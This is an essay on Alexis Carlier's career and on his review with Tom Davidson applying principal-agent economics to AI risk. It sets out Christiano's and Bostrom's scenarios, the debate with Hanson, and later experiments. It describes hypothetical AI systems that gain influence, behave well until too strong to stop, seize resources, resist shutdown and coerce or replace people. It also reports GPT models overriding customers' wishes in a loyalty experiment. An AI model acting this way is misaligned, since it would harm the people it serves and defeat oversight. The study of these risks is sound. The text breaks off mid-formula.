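# Alexis Carlier on AI risk scenarios and principal-agent theory

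## Alexis Carlier's career and the risk scenarios under discussion

Alexis Carlier is a researcher and entrepreneur who worked in the early 2020s on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage advanced AI. He now runs Asymmetric Security, a company that uses AI to investigate cyberattacks. While working on governance, he co-wrote two pieces on how AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Tom Davidson asked whether economists' models of delegation count against predictions of such a catastrophe. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Sam Clarke, Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers which routes to catastrophe seemed most likely.

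Researchers at the time had several competing scenarios for how AI might go wrong, and little basis for choosing among them. The review with Davidson tested some of these scenarios against principal-agent theory from economics. The survey measured how much researchers in the field agreed about the scenarios.

### From GovAI to cyber defence

Carlier began working in about 2020 at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a think tank that was then part of the University of Oxford. Accounts of his early role there differ. Entrepreneurs First, a startup investor, says that he "cofounded" GovAI, while MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, puts him on the "founding team". Carlier gave the most modest description in a February 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI-Pilled Cyber Defense*, where he said he had been on the "early team".

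GovAI's pages support the modest version. They date its founding to 2016, at Yale University, with Allan Dafoe as founding director, and credit Jade Leung as a co-founder. The stronger wording probably refers to 2021, when GovAI left Oxford. Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at the AI company DeepMind, and GovAI explained at the time that Oxford would not let him hold both jobs. GovAI became an independent nonprofit, and its relaunch announcement lists Carlier as Head of Strategy. Ben Garfinkel, who took over as acting director, singled out Carlier and two colleagues in his annual report for their work on the move, which included finding a new fiscal sponsor, redesigning the management structure and raising $3.8 million. Carlier therefore helped to re-establish GovAI as an independent body, about five years after Dafoe started it.

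Two of the papers he co-wrote in this period deal with attempts by AI researchers and companies to regulate themselves. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examines a 2020 experiment in which NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement on its possible effects on society. Carlier and his three co-authors collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. They found that about 10% effectively opted out, that the average statement ran to 169 words, and that, judging by word counts, authors wrote more about benefits than harms. They attributed these results partly to poor incentives and limited guidance, though some authors had clearly thought hard about the task.

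In *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023), Schuett, Reuel and Carlier set out the choices a company faces about such a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Their cautionary cases include Google's external council, which lasted a week, and Axon's board, where nine of eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them. Only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and the three authors expected many companies to oppose giving a board that much power.

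Carlier later worked at RAND, an American policy research organisation. MATS gives his role as AI security fellow, while Entrepreneurs First says he led AI security programmes there. In 2025 he founded Asymmetric Security with Zainab Ali Majid, who had spent more than five years at the security firm Stroz Friedberg leading investigations for large companies. Arghire reported in *Asymmetric Security Emerges From Stealth With $4.2 Million in Funding* that Susa Ventures led the company's first investment round.

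The company began with business email compromise, in which an attacker gains access to an email account and uses it to trick people into sending money or information. An AI agent first searches the account's logs for signs such as simultaneous logins from two distant places or a new rule that forwards incoming mail. Human investigators then check its reasoning. Carlier told The Cognitive Revolution that off-the-shelf models reached roughly 90% accuracy on these cases, which are among the simpler ones, but he thought that was far too low for the company to do without the humans. He said the system cut an investigation from between two days and a week to a few hours.

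### Carlier's views in 2026

Much of the interview concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Carlier said had not arrived. He used the term to mean a "drop-in remote worker", a system that can fully take over the remote work people do, including long-running tasks. Models in early 2026 were brilliant at some things but could not carry out sequences of tasks for long enough, and he thought this explained why they had changed the economy so little. He expected AGI to show up in GDP. The host, Nathan Labenz, objected that AI could shrink measured GDP by making services very cheap, and Carlier agreed that the quantity produced was probably a better measure.

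Carlier attributed models' uneven abilities to the way developers train them. In pre-training, a model learns from text across the internet, and its abilities tend to improve together. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which works best where a computer can check the answer, so the gains come in mathematics and programming. He said he did not expect models to become great poets for quite a while without a new approach to training.

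Carlier forecast a sharp change in cyberattacks. AI had helped attackers automate phishing emails, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up access, but it had not yet helped them much with anything else. He thought it was about to lower the skill needed for any given kind of attack. His example was ransomware, which organised, moderately skilled gangs use to encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. He expected that many more people would soon be able to do the same. He based the forecast on tests by AI developers and others, most of which, as he understood them, indicated that models were close to having such offensive skills.

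Carlier's answer to the threat is digital forensics, which means reconstructing from logs and other traces how an intruder got in, what they did and whether they are still there. Companies mostly use it after a breach because experts are scarce and expensive. He estimated that CrowdStrike, one of the largest security firms, had about 60 people doing this work. If AI made forensics cheap, a company could run investigations all the time and catch intruders that its automatic alarms miss.

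He did not expect this to happen by itself. A developer can train a model to attack by letting it try to break into systems. Training it to investigate takes records of real incidents, which victims keep private. Attack skills will therefore tend to improve faster unless someone collects the data and builds the tests for defence. In his view, this effort is worthwhile because current training lets a developer improve one skill without improving all the others.

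One worry is that security knowledge can help attackers as well as defenders. Carlier accepted this for vulnerability discovery, where the person who finds a hole can patch it or exploit it. He thought forensics was different, because the investigator asks "is there evidence of attackers here rather than can I break into this?" Labenz was unconvinced, since he expected people who study break-ins to be good at committing them. Carlier replied that, surprisingly, most are not, and that investigators and offensive hackers form separate communities with limited overlap in skills. He suspected that the same would hold for models, at least until they can learn continually and improve at everything quickly.

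That last step is a guess based on an impression of one profession. People specialise partly because they have limited time to learn, which is much less of a constraint for a large model. Knowing which traces give an intruder away also helps intruders. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that training a model in forensics probably helps attackers less than training it to find vulnerabilities would.

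### Principals, agents and rents

The 2020 review uses terms from economics, where a principal delegates a task and an agent carries it out. For example, shareholders delegate to a chief executive, and a homeowner delegates to a builder. Delegating is difficult because the agent may have different interests from the principal and usually knows more about the job or about how hard they are working.

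The economist Robin Hanson (2019) points out in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that agents always cost something because they use up real resources. An agency rent is what an agent earns beyond the minimum they would accept for the job, and it exists because the principal cannot fully observe what the agent knows or does. Suppose a repair will cost a builder either 800 or 1,000 dollars, and only the builder knows which. A homeowner who wants to be sure the repair gets done has to offer 1,000 dollars. If the repair costs 800, the builder keeps a rent of 200.

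Hidden effort can produce a rent too. Suppose a project succeeds with probability 0.8 if a worker tries hard and 0.4 if not, and that trying hard costs the worker the equivalent of 10 dollars. The employer sees only whether the project succeeded, and cannot fine the worker for failure. If the employer pays a bonus w for success and nothing otherwise, the worker will try hard only when 0.8w − 10 is at least 0.4w, so the bonus must be at least 25 dollars. At that bonus, expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20 dollars, which leaves the worker an expected rent of 10 dollars after the cost of effort. An employer who could watch the worker would pay 10 dollars for hard work and nothing for idling, and the worker would earn no rent.

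In the case of AI, the people who deploy a system are the principal and the system is the agent. A rent would be whatever money or influence the system gains because those people cannot see everything it knows or does.

### Three ways for AI to go wrong

The oldest scenario Carlier and Davidson considered is the superintelligence scenario, which they name after the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, a single AI system with goals hostile to human interests quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Bostrom's illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It bears people no ill will, but once it is powerful enough it gets rid of them, because they might switch it off and because it could turn their atoms into paperclips. In economic terms, Carlier and Davidson say, the scenario is largely about the principal's unawareness of the catastrophic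 things the agent can do.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, called this the "stereotyped image of AI catastrophe" and thought failure would probably look different. He described an alternative scenario in two parts.

Part 1 is a slow decline. Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, but much of what people care about is hard to measure, so AI systems end up pursuing proxies. For instance, if a city rewards a system for lowering the number of reported crimes, the system can succeed by discouraging victims from reporting them. Such gaps are familiar, and people can tolerate them as long as they can notice them and change the target. As AI systems take over more of running society, in ways people can no longer follow, correction gets harder until humans lose the ability to steer.

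Christiano explained in the comments under the post that he was not picturing machines that kill people at this stage. He imagined developers training their systems to produce results that people would rate as acceptable on video. Once things had gone wrong, the videos would still look fine, and the facts that revealed the problem would be too complicated for humans to understand. The researcher Carl Shulman doubted that this halfway state could last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, and that people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly everything else. Christiano agreed that the period might be short in calendar time, but thought it was the last one in which anybody could still have avoided the disaster.

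In part 2, training may happen to produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, much as natural selection favours organisms that spread. Testing may fail to weed them out, because doing well on developers' tests helps a system gain influence. Such a system behaves usefully for a while. In one of Christiano's examples, which Hanson quotes, an automated law enforcement system then abruptly starts seizing resources and defending itself against attempts to shut it down. If many automated systems fail this way at once, society may be unable to recover.

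Early readers took "influence" to mean persuasion. Shulman complained that the wording hid how violent the outcome would be, and Christiano conceded the point, saying that control of the military was a central example of what he meant. Christiano saw little reason to fear that a badly chosen target, the problem in part 1, would lead an AI to kill everyone. He attributed that risk instead to goals that arise inside a system during training, as in part 2.

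Neither part requires a single dominant machine or a sudden leap in ability. Christiano left these out on purpose, setting his story in something close to business as usual so that readers who doubted a sudden leap could not dismiss the whole risk. Wei Dai, another commenter, still found the older scenario quite plausible, for example if a great deal of spare computing hardware were already in place when researchers found the last missing idea. Christiano thought people would more likely than not solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. But economists have tools for studying a world in which many AI systems do ordinary delegated work, and Hanson told Christiano that his fear did not fit what economists had learned about agency failures.

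## Does the economics of delegation count against AI catastrophe?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Robin Hanson accepted that AI systems might earn rents but disputed how large they would be. He expected both the rents and people's losses from imperfect delegation to grow roughly in proportion to how much people delegate and the value they get from it. More capable AI would then leave both people and AI better off. As Hanson read him, Christiano feared that AI would gain so much, and people would lose so much, that people would end up catastrophically worse off than before. Hanson knew of nothing in the research on agency to support that.

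He listed several things that economists have found to make delegation harder, including hidden information, noisy measures of results, agents with few substitutes and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. The agent's intelligence is not on the list. Economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, which Hanson took to mean infinitely smart, and they still find modest rents. (They usually model the principal as perfectly rational too, so the comparison with AI is less direct than it looks.)

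Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old king or queen looking for people to manage the kingdom. He suspected that the child would do better, on average, by picking a more capable adviser. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, responded with examples of real child monarchs. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and then probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days.

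One commenter objected that Armstrong had chosen his cases selectively. A better test would be to compare how often advisers depose child and adult rulers, since the gap in ability is wider with a child, but Armstrong had no figures for that. Another commenter thought Hanson had addressed the average agent, while Christiano worried that at least one powerful AI would turn dangerous. More capable agents could improve most reigns but still make the worst ones worse.

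Christiano himself answered that the child suffers when the king next door gets much smarter advisers. To keep up, the child has to defer more and more to advisers whose work is too complex for a child to follow. Hanson's example omits this pressure, because his monarch can pick an adviser without worrying about what other monarchs do.

Hanson concluded that the burden of argument lay with anyone who thought AI radically different from the cases in the literature, which he counted at 234,000 papers on Google Scholar. When Carlier and Davidson wrote that he saw "strong evidence" in the literature against such high rents, he replied, "I didn't say that", and repeated his sentence about the burden. The correction is fair, because he had claimed a default expectation, which is easier to overturn than a proof. One way to overturn it is to show that catastrophe does not depend on high rents, as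 Carlier and Davidson argued using Christiano's scenarios.

### Where rents come from

The earlier example of hidden effort, where a bonus of 25 leaves the agent a rent of 10, helps test these claims. Suppose success is worth 100 to the principal. If the agent works, the principal on average receives 80 and pays 20, which leaves 60. With perfect monitoring, the principal would pay only 10 and keep 70.

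Now suppose shirking succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, so a good result is weaker evidence that the agent worked. The agent will work only if 0.8w − 10 is at least 0.5w, which requires a bonus of 33.3. Expected pay rises to 26.7 and the rent to 16.7.

If shirking succeeds with probability 0.6, the principal must offer a bonus of 50 to get the agent to work, and would then keep only 40. The principal does better to offer no bonus and collect 60 while the agent shirks. The agent then earns no rent, but the principal still gets 10 less than with perfect monitoring. Hanson calls this kind of loss "agency failure" and points out that it can occur without any increase in rents.

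| Case | Success bonus | Agent's rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect monitoring | none (10 for working) | 0 | 70 |
| Shirking succeeds with probability 0.4 | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| Shirking succeeds with probability 0.5 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 53.3 |
| Shirking succeeds with probability 0.6 | none | 0 | 60 |
| As in the 0.4 case, with success worth 200 and effort costing 20 | 50 | 20 | 120 |

The last row is Hanson's proportional growth. Everything doubles, including what the principal keeps.

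Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents "will get some rents" when interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. Wei Dai, commenting under their review, asked why competition would not remove those rents, since agents could bid against one another to work for less. Wei Dai also pointed to a lecture with a model in which the agent earns no rent under these same conditions.

Suppose, in the first version of the example, that a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 24. The rival would expect to gain 9.2 from working and 9.6 from shirking, so it will shirk, and the principal can expect only 0.4 × 76 = 30.4. A sensible principal therefore rejects the offer, and the hired agent still earns a rent of 10 however many identical agents want the job.

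The rent would disappear if the agents had money. They would then bid up to 10 for the right to do the job, and the winner would still work hard for the bonus of 25. The principal would get 70, the same as with perfect monitoring. The rent in this example therefore comes from hidden effort combined with the agent's inability to pay up front. Models that let the principal charge the agent, or fine it for failure, have no such rent, which probably explains the lecture.

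Carlier, who posts as apc, agreed that the sentence was inaccurate. He and Davidson changed it to say that AI agents "could get some rents". They also replaced a statement that agents would "inevitably" extract rents with one saying that the literature is consistent with AI agents doing so. Carlier still thought it very plausible that AI agents would extract rents, because eliminating rents would take something close to perfect competition between agents. The example suggests that even perfect competition might not be enough if the agents have no money.

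Competition helps the principal when agents differ. A principal who can choose between an agent that would earn a rent of 10 and one that would earn 16.7 will hire the first. Carlier and Davidson expected strong competition between AIs, because copying an AI is much easier than training another worker. In the example, though, copies of a single system would all need the same bonus, so the principal would gain more from having different systems to choose between. Carlier and Davidson also expected rents to rise if tasks became more complex or AI systems became harder to monitor. They found no economic research on rents earned by AI agents, but thought modelling these rents was tractable.

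### Rents and influence in Christiano's scenarios

When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario needed extremely high rents, he said it did not. In his view, rents make AI systems collectively richer, so humanity, once the only superpower, gains a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People would probably be richer with AI than without it, but they also care about their share of influence over the future, and that share would shrink.

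On this account, AIs need only ordinary rents, and the large loss comes later, when they use the influence those rents have bought. Carlier and Davidson compared this to an employee who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer. A model of the job can predict her wages but not what she does with them. They concluded that findings of modest rents do not count against Christiano's scenarios. The findings do not support the scenarios either, because economists' models leave open whether AIs would use their wealth to shape the future or to fight people for control of it.

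In the first version of the example, working creates a surplus of 70 after the cost of effort, and the agent gets a rent of 10, or one seventh of the surplus. If all work were like this, and AIs and people saved and invested alike, AIs would end up with about a seventh of the new wealth. To become the dominant power, they would need larger rents, a greater willingness to save, better investments or some other source of influence. Carlier and Davidson therefore called the size of rents a crucial consideration, even though Christiano's scenario does not need rents to be unusually large.

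An AI must also be able to keep what it earns. Carlier and Davidson noted that it might put money in a bank account, gain influence over people, or buy and run computer hardware. This would be hard for a system that its owners switch off after each task. Carlier and Davidson suggested studying cases in which enslaved people earned rents, since AIs would at first have owners too. Hanson had made a similar comparison. He expected most of the wealth that AI generates to go to its owners, just as most of what enslaved people earned above subsistence went to theirs.

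Hanson was not satisfied with Christiano's answer. He had seen an earlier version in 2019, and that September he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it had left him "kind of baffled", because he had thought agency failure was the whole point of Christiano's original post. If the worry was about the distribution of wealth, he did not see why AI would shift wealth more, or more suddenly, than other large social changes. In his own post, Hanson had mentioned that AIs might save and eventually control most capital, but he had called this a well-known concern and said it was not the one Christiano had in mind.

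Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading was reasonable. Christiano had written that proxies would "come apart" over time and that people would get richer "for a while", which sounds like a prediction that things would eventually get worse in absolute terms.

Some of Christiano's examples also fit Hanson's reading better than the later explanation. In part 1, investors who want to do good end up with advisers who manipulate them into believing they have done so. Those advisers are failing at their job, so this is an ordinary agency failure. The account in which the loss comes later suits part 2, where systems behave well until they are strong enough to stop doing so.

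Ben Garfinkel, later GovAI's acting director, raised a historical objection to part 1. Since the industrial revolution, people have relied on more proxies and pursued them harder, and life has kept getting better. This is good evidence against the idea that heavier use of proxies makes people poorer. It is weaker evidence against Christiano's clarified view, in which people can get richer while losing their share of influence. It also comes from a period when people could notice and replace bad proxies, an ability Christiano expects them to lose.

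The clarified view depends on the claim that having a smaller share matters to people even if they are richer. Carlier and Davidson were not entirely sure why it should. Their best guess was that resources are finite and influence is zero-sum, so whatever AIs gain, people lose. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life might accept that trade, but it is much worse for someone who cares about what happens to the rest of the universe.

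### An action the principal does not know about

In the superintelligence scenario, the disaster happens while the AI is doing the job its designers gave it, because it finds a way of doing the job that they had not thought of. No later stage in which the AI spends its earnings is needed. A standard principal-agent model rules this out because the principal knows every action open to the agent and can always decline to delegate, so on average delegating cannot leave the principal worse off than having no agent.

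The result changes if the first version of the example includes an action that the principal does not know about. This action makes success certain and costs the agent nothing, but it does 1,000 of harm to the principal. At the bonus of 25, working and shirking are each worth 10 to the agent and the new action is worth 25, so the agent takes it. The principal receives 100, pays out 25 and suffers the harm, ending at minus 925.

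This can happen even if the agent isn't hostile to the principal, and the agent gains only 25 from it. Carlier and Davidson described the scenario as one of very high agency rents because they measured rents by how much the principal lost. Hanson's distinction between rents and agency failure works better here, since the agent's rent is small and the failure is enormous.

The microeconomist Daniel Garrett explained to them why economists have paid little attention to such cases. They had asked him about an AI that controls the climate, an example they half remembered from a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. Garrett imagined a principal who rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and thinks that capturing and storing the gas is the only way to do it. If there is also a chemical reaction that does the job but indirectly kills everyone, the principal may have given the agent an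 incentive to kill everyone. (In Russell's actual example, a machine restores the acidity of the oceans with a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.)

Garrett thought economists might have neglected this kind of unawareness because the conclusion is "so immediate". In the example, the whole result comes from adding one action and assuming that the principal has overlooked it. He also warned against reading the literature as showing that such outcomes "cannot happen". Economists who find modest rents in standard models assume that the principal overlooks nothing, so their results are not evidence that AI designers will overlook nothing.

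Carlier and Davidson had found a few models with unawareness, but they doubted that much more could be learned from new ones. In one they found, an employer does not know that a worker can improve short-term results in a way that reduces the employer's future benefit. The worker does so and the employer suffers, which Carlier and Davidson did not find surprising.

They also argued that such models assume the point in dispute. The AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks that "simple terms in the objective" would easily prevent harmful behaviour. In the example, such a term would be a clause cancelling the bonus if the harm occurs. The clause works if the harm shows up before payday, because the agent then gets nothing from the harmful action and 10 from working. But the principal has to think of the clause first, and no model of the contract can show whether real designers would think of every clause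 they need.

Their remaining doubt was that an economist building the model would have to make up a superintelligent system's possible actions and their effects, like the 1,000 of harm in the example, because nobody knows what such a system might be able to do.

### The dispute over simple models

Hanson replied that real agency relations surely contain plenty of unawareness, and that economists would have had good reason to add it to their models if models without it left much of what happens unexplained. He argued that people worried about AI therefore had to say either that unawareness of AI's actions differs in type or scale from the ordinary kind, or that models of unawareness would be a real contribution to economics. In the second case, he thought they had a mild duty to build some.

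Carlier answered that the economists he had spoken to thought such models were possible but uninformative, because the conclusions follow almost immediately from the assumptions. He acknowledged that a larger group might have disagreed more. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful, and said that a model should be judged by its usefulness, however simple it is.

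He is right that simplicity is not a defect. But the supply and demand model is useful partly because economists can measure its inputs. If they know how buyers and sellers respond to prices, they can work out who will bear a new tax, and the answer often surprises people. In a model of unawareness, the missing input is whether the principal has overlooked a disastrous action, which is hard to measure when nobody has thought of that action.

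Davidson chose the other of Hanson's two options. He agreed that the superintelligence scenario involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary human cases, and that this departure from past experience counts against the scenario. But he added that the departure follows fairly naturally if one system suddenly becomes far more intelligent than people. The disagreement then depends on how likely such a leap is, which models of delegation cannot help estimate.

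A simple model does seem useful for one kind of unawareness. In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson described a principal who knows that the agent might do something catastrophic, without knowing what, and who delegates anyway because of competition, perhaps during a war. In the example, let p be the probability that the harmful action exists. The principal can expect 60(1 − p) − 925p from delegating, which is better than doing without an agent if p is below about 6%. If other people bear 900 of the 1,000 in harm, the principal loses only 25 when the harm occurs, and will delegate at any probability below about 71%.

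Carlier and Davidson thought this problem belonged to public economics, which studies harm to third parties, and did not pursue it. The calculation gives Hanson's side some support, since a very simple model shows how much more risk a developer will take when most of the damage falls on others. However, the value of p still has to come from outside the model.

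## How well existing models of delegation fit AI agents

Carlier and Davidson ended *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* with five general difficulties in applying economists' models to AI, in order of seriousness. These difficulties bear on Hanson's argument about the burden of proof, because the strength of his default expectation depends on how closely AI resembles the relationships economists have studied.

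### Principals who understand less than their agents

In most AI risk scenarios, the AI is more intelligent than the people who deploy it. Carlier and Davidson thought this was the most serious problem, because economists have rarely modelled such a gap. They said they had searched extensively, including by talking to several contract theorists, and had found two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In one of them, the modeller can choose whose reasoning to limit.

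The microeconomist Takuro Yamashita told Carlier and Davidson that economists could model a principal with limited rationality, but mostly hadn't because of the questions they were studying. For example, economists who study how firms exploit their customers' mistakes treat the firm as the principal and the customer as the agent, so the agent is the one who reasons badly. According to a survey of behavioural contract theory that Carlier and Davidson also quoted, researchers almost always pair a fully rational principal with an agent who has some psychological quirk.

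This weakens Hanson's observation that economists have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome. A reply under Armstrong's post on child monarchs pointed out that they also wouldn't have found this if nobody had ever modelled the problem. If every agent in a model is perfectly rational, economists cannot make one smarter and see what changes.

Readers could not check the search. LessWrong, the online forum where the review appeared, made it a "curated" post. In its curation notice, LessWrong praised the amount of research but complained that Carlier and Davidson had not explained how they searched, even though much of their conclusion rested on not finding papers. It asked for a description like those in systematic reviews, so that others could repeat the search and spot gaps. The criticism is fair. Yamashita's explanation and the survey make it believable that such models are rare,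 but the count of two covers only the models Carlier and Davidson happened to find.

### Results that depend on the details

Economists' results also depend heavily on their assumptions. Carlier and Davidson quoted a standard textbook's concession that very few general results exist about the best form of contract. Applied economists get more definite answers by assuming more about the problem, which makes the answers less general. In the hidden-effort example, a small rise in the chance that shirking succeeds eliminated the agent's rent. Carlier and Davidson concluded that nobody should expect a single answer to how large AI rents will be.

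Hanson objected that there were thousands of similar critiques of economic theory, and that people could make the same complaint about any theory in any field. One reader responded that the complaint has more force against some fields than others, since physicists can send a probe to a distant planet while practical economics is largely guesswork. Carlier and Davidson replied to Hanson that they had not dismissed economic theory. They expected new models to be useful, and doubted only what people could infer from old models of different situations. Hanson answered that this was still the generic complaint.

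He is right that the complaint about sensitivity to assumptions is generic, but it is more serious in some cases than in others. Sensitivity matters little when the assumptions roughly fit the case, but a principal who cannot follow what the agent is doing is far from the textbook cases. Fragile models are also as poor a basis for expecting modest AI rents as for expecting enormous ones.

Carlier and Davidson added that rents are too narrow a measure, because an AI could do great harm without earning unusually large ones.

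### Contracts that nobody can enforce

Most of these models assume that someone will enforce the contract. The textbook's benchmark is a court that perfectly enforces any lawful agreement. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong argued that Hanson's whole case depended on this assumption. He said Hanson had looked at economics instead of politics, and so had considered only settings where strong institutions punish the worst behaviour. The deposed child monarchs had no such protection. Armstrong did not think people could count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI, though he called this a separate question that needed its own investigation.

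Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to look for past situations as strange as the ones they were imagining. They suggested military security, where guards have sometimes killed the leaders they were protecting. They thought this was closer to many AI risk scenarios than the usual principal-agent model.

They agreed with Armstrong that enforcement would fail if AI became powerful so quickly that nobody could punish it. But they thought it reasonable to assume that contracts can be enforced while AIs are about as smart as people, or if other powerful AIs do the enforcing. They also cited Garfinkel's argument that contracts should be enforceable wherever AIs are in use, because people who could not hold AIs to their contracts would promptly notice and stop using the AIs.

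A commenter found this plausible but far from certain, and offered several counterexamples. An AI might behave well until it was too strong to stop, or its abilities might jump before anyone had time to learn from mistakes. In part 1 of Christiano's scenario, people are getting richer and may see no reason to give up their AIs. They might notice that the contracts do not hold, decide that the losses are small compared with the benefits, and carry on until a rare disaster or a competitive race catches them unprepared. This last possibility seems the hardest to dismiss, since it requires neither deception nor a sudden jump in abilities. The commenter still accepted that trial and error gives people some protection.

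Some contracts hold without a court to enforce them because both sides want to keep doing business with each other. Carlier and Davidson doubted that this incentive would restrain an AI that the police and military could not restrain. Instead of trading with people, such an AI could copy itself to do the work, coerce people into doing it, or deal with other AIs.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more hopeful. The paper models an AI that cares nothing for people, wants resources they own, and becomes too strong for them to punish. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, plundering them drives them away. If they cannot leave, a patient AI still leaves them part of what they make, because ruined people will produce less for it to take later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in them may pay them in advance if they threaten to produce only what they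 need to survive. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people have no credible sanctions and no way out, and the AI cares little about the future.

All these restraints depend on people producing something the AI wants. An AI that could replace those people with copies of itself would lose little by ruining them, so Thompson's result does not remove Carlier and Davidson's doubt.

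Another commenter thought people would probably delegate to AI much as they delegate to computers, by writing software, so legal contracts were the wrong comparison. On this view, the "contract" is the set of motives developers give the AI. The AI follows it because those motives are its own, and it has reason to preserve them. The commenter saw complications, such as an AI that agrees to change its motives as part of a bargain, or a program so complicated that nobody understands what it will do.

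One of the review's authors replied that models include motives in the agent's utility function, which describes what it wants, and treat enforcement as a separate background assumption. But the author accepted that enforcement was not a decisive objection to using principal-agent theory and would not be a problem by default.

Treating an AI's motives as the contract removes the need for a court, but developers still have to produce the motives they intended. In part 2 of Christiano's scenario, they fail to do so. Even when training works, they may have specified the wrong thing. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) had already compared AI alignment to incomplete contracting, where agreements cannot spell out what to do in every situation.

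### What an AI's pay would be

Carlier and Davidson thought the absence of wages was the least serious difficulty. AIs will probably work for people by default rather than for pay, but a modeller can replace the wage with something the AI cares about. Their example was compute, the processing power an AI runs on. A rent would then be extra compute the AI could use for its own purposes.

Later writers disagree about whether such incentives would work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that incentive pay "has no purchase" on an artificial agent. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) is more cautious. It argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might all be ineffective when agents make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale people cannot match.

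In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes treating an AI assistant's computing budget and permissions as its pay. In an experiment with two language models and 60 tasks, mentioning incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect. Changing the resources the models actually received raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. But more compute helps a model solve a hard problem whether or not the model values compute, so the result does not show that an AI will work harder to earn it.

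The form of payment matters more than Carlier and Davidson suggested. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) point out in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that rewards for AI can be free, since a designer can increase them without spending money. The AI cannot save free rewards or spend them on influence. Compute is scarce and useful for many purposes, so a principal-agent model in which the AI is paid in compute can produce the kind of rent that worried Christiano, while one with free rewards may not.

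Economists also have models without wages, in which the principal decides what the agent is allowed to do. The equivalent for AI is "boxing", or confining a system so that it can take only certain actions. Carlier and Davidson did not expect these models to help, because economists who use them assume that the restrictions will hold, and it is uncertain whether they would hold for an AI.

### Models and experiments since the review

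The review was well received among AI safety researchers. The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, summarised it in issue 88 in February 2020. Garfinkel wrote later that year that he was "pretty persuaded" by its conclusion, although he had commented on a draft. One reader thanked Carlier and Davidson for publishing even though the idea had not worked. They replied that they would not have put it that way, because new models could still show how much rent AI agents would extract.

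Some later work has tested whether conflicts between principals and AI agents occur. In *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) ran 960 trials with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 acting as a shopping assistant. In half the trials, the assistant had to serve a customer who wanted an electric car while also being devoted to Shell's profits. It could buy a Tesla or a petrol Porsche, and it was told whether the customer, the company, both or neither would see its explanation.

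The assistant sometimes overrode the customer, depending on the model, its settings and who would see the explanation. In the other trials, where it was supposed to follow OpenAI's values, it consistently refused to rent a customer a Nazi propaganda film and chose a romantic comedy instead. Phelps and Ranson had written the conflicts of loyalty into the prompts, so they learned how the models handled them. The experiment was not designed to measure what an AI could gain for itself.

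Researchers were still calling for principal-agent models of AI in 2026. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues for using them to study systems in which one AI assigns tasks to others. It illustrates the theory with a textbook case about a worker in a gold mine. Other economists and computer scientists have built new models, but the agent in them is not always an AI.

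In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026), the agent is the company that sells access to a language model. The customer cannot see which model the company ran, so the company can save money by secretly using a cheaper one. If it runs model i, its expected gain is

U(i) = T(i) − c(i),

where T(i) is the payment it can expect and c(i) is the cost of the computing. Saig and colleagues design contracts in which the customer makes a cheap check first and then decides whether a more expensive one is worthwhile.

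They tried this on data from a test of 805 prompts, with three OpenAI models for the company to choose from. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. Under the best contract, the customer sends short answers to a human, who compares each with an answer from GPT-4. The company gets 47 cents if its short answer wins and 3 cents for a long answer, which nobody inspects. If a winning answer is worth two dollars, the customer gains $1.00 on average, 14% more than under the best contract without the optional second check.

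The company can earn a rent for the same reason as the worker in the hidden-effort example, but the AI gets nothing. The company, which is the agent, is also not more capable than the customer, its principal, in the sense that Carlier and Davidson meant. The customer doesn't know which model the company used, but reasons perfectly well about what the company is likely to do.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, comes closer to what they asked for, because the agent is an AI. A firm's owner gives it computing capacity A. It diverts an amount b to a task of its own and uses the rest for the firm, choosing b to maximise

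J = m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b).

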